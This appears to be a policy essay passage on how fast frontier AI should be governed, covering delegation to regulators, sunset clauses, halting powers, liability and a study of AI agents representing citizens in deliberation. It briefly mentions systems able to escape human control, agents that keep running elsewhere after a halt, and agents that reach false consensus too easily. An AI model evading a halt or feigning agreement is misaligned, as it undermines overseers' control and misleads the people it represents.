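Something like a speed limit now has support inside the industry. In July, as Perez recounts, more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies asked for an international way to control how fast AI development is automated. Two months later Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, suggested stationing evaluators inside companies and agreeing on checkpoints for new capabilities. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind backed him within the day. No law enforces any of these proposals. Koh and Sanguanmoo favour a cap on the grounds that a firm's own judgement of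 the right speed differs from society's.

### Slow statutes and quick details

An adaptive limit needs somebody with authority to change it every few months, which no legislature could do. Legislators usually take as long as they need to settle the purposes, the powers, who holds them and how people can appeal. A regulator then sets and revises the tests, thresholds and reporting forms under delegated power. The EU divided the work this way for its compute threshold. Enow adds *regulatory sandboxes*, in which companies test products under temporary rules and legislators use the results to write permanent ones.

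Delegating decisions to an agency does not guarantee speed. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) argues that an agency certifying AI models must be free to restructure its process as the technology advances. But in the United States, criteria for certifying models would probably count as substantive rules, so the agency would have to publish a proposal and invite comments. Significant rules also go to the White House for review. The main ways around these steps are the exceptions for military functions, foreign affairs and emergencies. These exceptions are tempting for frontier AI, but they remove the steps at which outsiders can object. The export controls of June 2026 were issued through a similar shortcut.

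Legislators who delegate also face a problem that *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (2025) borrows from administrative law. The body that receives the power knows more than the legislators and may want different things. Two standard safeguards are public participation and judicial review. In "hard look" review, a judge checks whether the agency examined the relevant evidence and gave reasons for its decision. Judges often lack the background to say whether a technical decision was correct, but they can tell whether officials gave any reasons. That would have been a useful check on a letter that barred foreigners from two models without specifying the danger.

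How much to delegate matters too. Canada's failed AI bill left to later regulations not only details, such as a compute threshold might be, but the meaning of "high-impact", and so the basic question of which kinds of system the law would cover.

Capture is harder to guard against. Dickinson points out that regulators who lack expertise in a new field turn to the industry for it. Quick updating may make this worse, because it replaces one large public argument with many small technical ones, and only the companies have the resources to follow them all. Officials can also be too cautious. Dickinson gives the example of medicines, where officials are blamed for approving a harmful drug but seldom for delaying a useful one. Perez would give independent evaluators, as well as the regulator, an enforceable right to the evidence about a model. This seems the most practical protection against both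 errors, because people outside the agency could then show that it had been too lenient or too strict.

Legislators often promise to revisit a law and then don't. A sunset clause is one remedy, but legislators seldom use it. Among the misinformation laws from around the world examined in *Beyond Falsehoods 2026* (2026), sunset clauses and compulsory reviews are uncommon except in measures against Covid-19. Legislators could expect the Covid-19 emergency to end, but they have no such expectation about AI. A review date with no penalty for missing it is even weaker than a sunset clause. British ministers faced no penalty when they missed their own dates for an AI bill and a consultation.

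Under a sunset clause, a law lapses if nobody acts, and whom this helps depends on the law. When a duty to report incidents is due to expire, its opponents only have to block the vote to renew it, whereas ministers who want to keep an emergency power have to come back and justify it. Sunsets therefore suit powers to restrict, and a fixed review without automatic expiry suits protections for the public.

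Another design ties reviews to events. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (2026), which concerns robots that run on general AI models, recommends rules that adjust when a measured trigger occurs. It also recommends tracking how long institutions take to learn of a change and respond. For frontier AI, the trigger might be growth in time horizons. At METR's November rate, a review after each doubling would occur more than three times a year, which is probably too often, while a review after each tenfold increase would occur about once a year. But a trigger fails if nobody can measure it, as happened in the summer of 2026 when METR ran out of long tasks, so a law would also need a deadline for the review.

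### AI tools for deliberation

If deliberation is worthwhile but too slow, AI might speed it up. Canada's ministry used language models to sort answers. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) tested a more ambitious approach, in which AI agents interview members of the public and then argue on their behalf.

In one study, 746 Americans each did three tasks in random order. Every task ended in a budget divided among four AI safety priorities, such as limits on government surveillance and personal ownership of data. In one task, the participant joined a discussion with four AI agents playing other people. In another, an agent interviewed the participant and then took part in such a discussion for them. In the third, a single AI model interviewed the participant and wrote the policy alone.

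Participants rated their satisfaction at 7.6 out of 10 when they took part themselves, 6.9 when an agent represented them and 6.1 when the single model decided. Anthis and colleagues report that representation by an agent closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single model and direct participation, and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness. The 68% comes from a detailed questionnaire, while on the ten-point rating the agents closed a little over half of the gap.

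Even the method participants liked best involved no other people, so the experiment did not compare agents with a public meeting. When asked to imagine a discussion with other people, participants split evenly over whether they would prefer it to sending an agent. They also changed their own budgets by 13.9 percentage points when an agent spoke for them, compared with 15.4 otherwise. The difference is small, but part of the purpose of deliberation is for people to change their minds after hearing others.

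The risks are clearer in a separate set of nearly 6,000 discussions among agents representing simulated people. An agent had more influence on the final budget if it was told to write longer messages, cooperate less or state numerical demands, and if it spoke later. Agents running on Claude Opus 5 had the most influence and those on Mistral Large the least. People who know how to instruct an agent, or can pay for a better one, could therefore gain an advantage much like that of well-staffed organisations in an ordinary consultation. About 80% of the human participants were moderately or extremely worried about manipulation.

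The agents also agreed too easily. In 1,000 trials of writing a policy statement in ordinary language, they reached agreement at the earliest possible moment every time, and the simulated people were readily satisfied. Only a fixed budget forced them to disagree. A ministry that used such a system to draft a broad strategy might get a false consensus much faster than Canada did. All eight researchers list Google DeepMind as an affiliation, so the method also comes from a company that the resulting policies might regulate. However, they published these weaknesses themselves and recommend using the agents to amplify human input, not replace it.

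Collecting opinions faster would in any case have helped Canada little, because most of the delay came after the public had given its views. The tools may help more with a draft. A committee could find out overnight how several hundred people's agents reacted to a proposed clause, then ask the people themselves about the points in dispute. Some parliaments already use AI to transcribe debates, help draft amendments and analyse submissions, according to the University of Birmingham's *Parliaments must modernise to avoid AI-induced executive dominance*. Its contributor Franklin De Vrieze, of the Westminster Foundation for Democracy, warns that if governments adopt such tools and parliaments do not, ministers will become even more independent of the legislators meant to check them.

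### Matching the speed to the decision

The five approaches conflict less when applied to particular decisions, because frontier AI raises very different kinds of decisions. The right speed for each depends mostly on whether the harm is reversible, how fast the relevant facts change, and how much people disagree about values. An emergency power to halt a model and a rule on who pays for accidents differ on all three.

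| | Halting a dangerous model | Deciding who is liable for harm |
|---|---|---|
| **Can anybody undo the harm?** | Often not, if the model helps somebody build a weapon or damage infrastructure | Often, since money can compensate for many ordinary losses |
| **How fast do the relevant facts change?** | Within hours or days, as people find new ways round safeguards | Over years, since the question is who controls a system and who can prevent harm |
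| **How far do people disagree on values?** | Little about stopping a model in the middle of an attack, more about acting on a suspicion | A good deal about whether victims or developers should bear the cost of unexplained accidents |
| **Suitable speed** | Hours to use the power, after a legislature has created it | A year or more of public inquiry, with courts applying existing law in the meantime |

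The power to halt AI involves slow decisions as well as fast ones. Perez breaks it into four questions: what can technically be stopped, who may order the stop, what evidence justifies it, and whose knowledge counts. A legislature can settle most of this before any emergency, but few have. Perez examined 40 AI laws, policies and other instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam, and found that only seven contain binding duties on stopping. Under the EU's AI Act, high-risk systems must have a "stop" button or similar, and organisations that use them must suspend them in some circumstances. But the Act does not settle who may order a suspension, on what evidence, or when the system may start again.

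Perez's simplest comparison is with the red button on an escalator, which anyone may press. In February 2026, passengers at a station near Boston walked past a man trapped in an escalator for more than twenty minutes without pressing it, and he died ten days later. When anyone may press a button, it can happen that no one is responsible for pressing it, so a law on halting AI should name the official responsible. Stopping unnecessarily can also do harm. A sudden stop can injure people on an escalator, and switching off a model that hundreds of millions of people use would interrupt hospitals and businesses that had done nothing wrong. An AI agent may also run across several companies' systems, so stopping it in one place would leave it working in another.

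The British business committee's proposed power to halt deployment would need these details, and a procedure for restarting, before ministers could use it well. In June the American government let trusted organisations back first, and everybody else after Anthropic had trained a better filter. That was a sensible sequence, but officials improvised it. A statute could make a halt expire after a few weeks unless officials published their reasons and persuaded a court or regulator to extend it. The deadline would protect the company, and would do the public little harm if the danger was real, because officials would have evidence to justify an extension.

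New liability rules can wait longer, because victims have some remedy in the meantime. Dickinson is right that courts can start with negligence and product liability, and an inquiry could learn from their early cases where existing law fails. The inquiry would then have to consider strict liability, which protects victims who cannot prove what went wrong inside a neural network but makes careful developers pay too. The cases cannot settle whether that is fair, and legislators have better standing to decide it than a regulator or a minister acting quickly. Very large harms are an exception because no developer could pay for them, so lawmakers would have to deal with them mainly through prevention.

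Decisions are hardest when some of their features favour speed and others favour slow inquiry. The British human rights committee wanted to ban the development of systems able to escape human control. The harm could be irreversible and the facts change every few months, both of which favour speed, but people disagree deeply about whether the benefits of such systems would justify the risk, which favours slow inquiry. A temporary halt at a defined capability, with an expiry date and a concurrent public inquiry, would suit that combination better than a permanent ban or another year of hearings with no restraint in place. The biologists' moratorium on gene splicing in the 1970s worked this way, but frontier AI companies are large, private and in competition across borders, so a temporary halt would depend on inspectors having access to them before it began.
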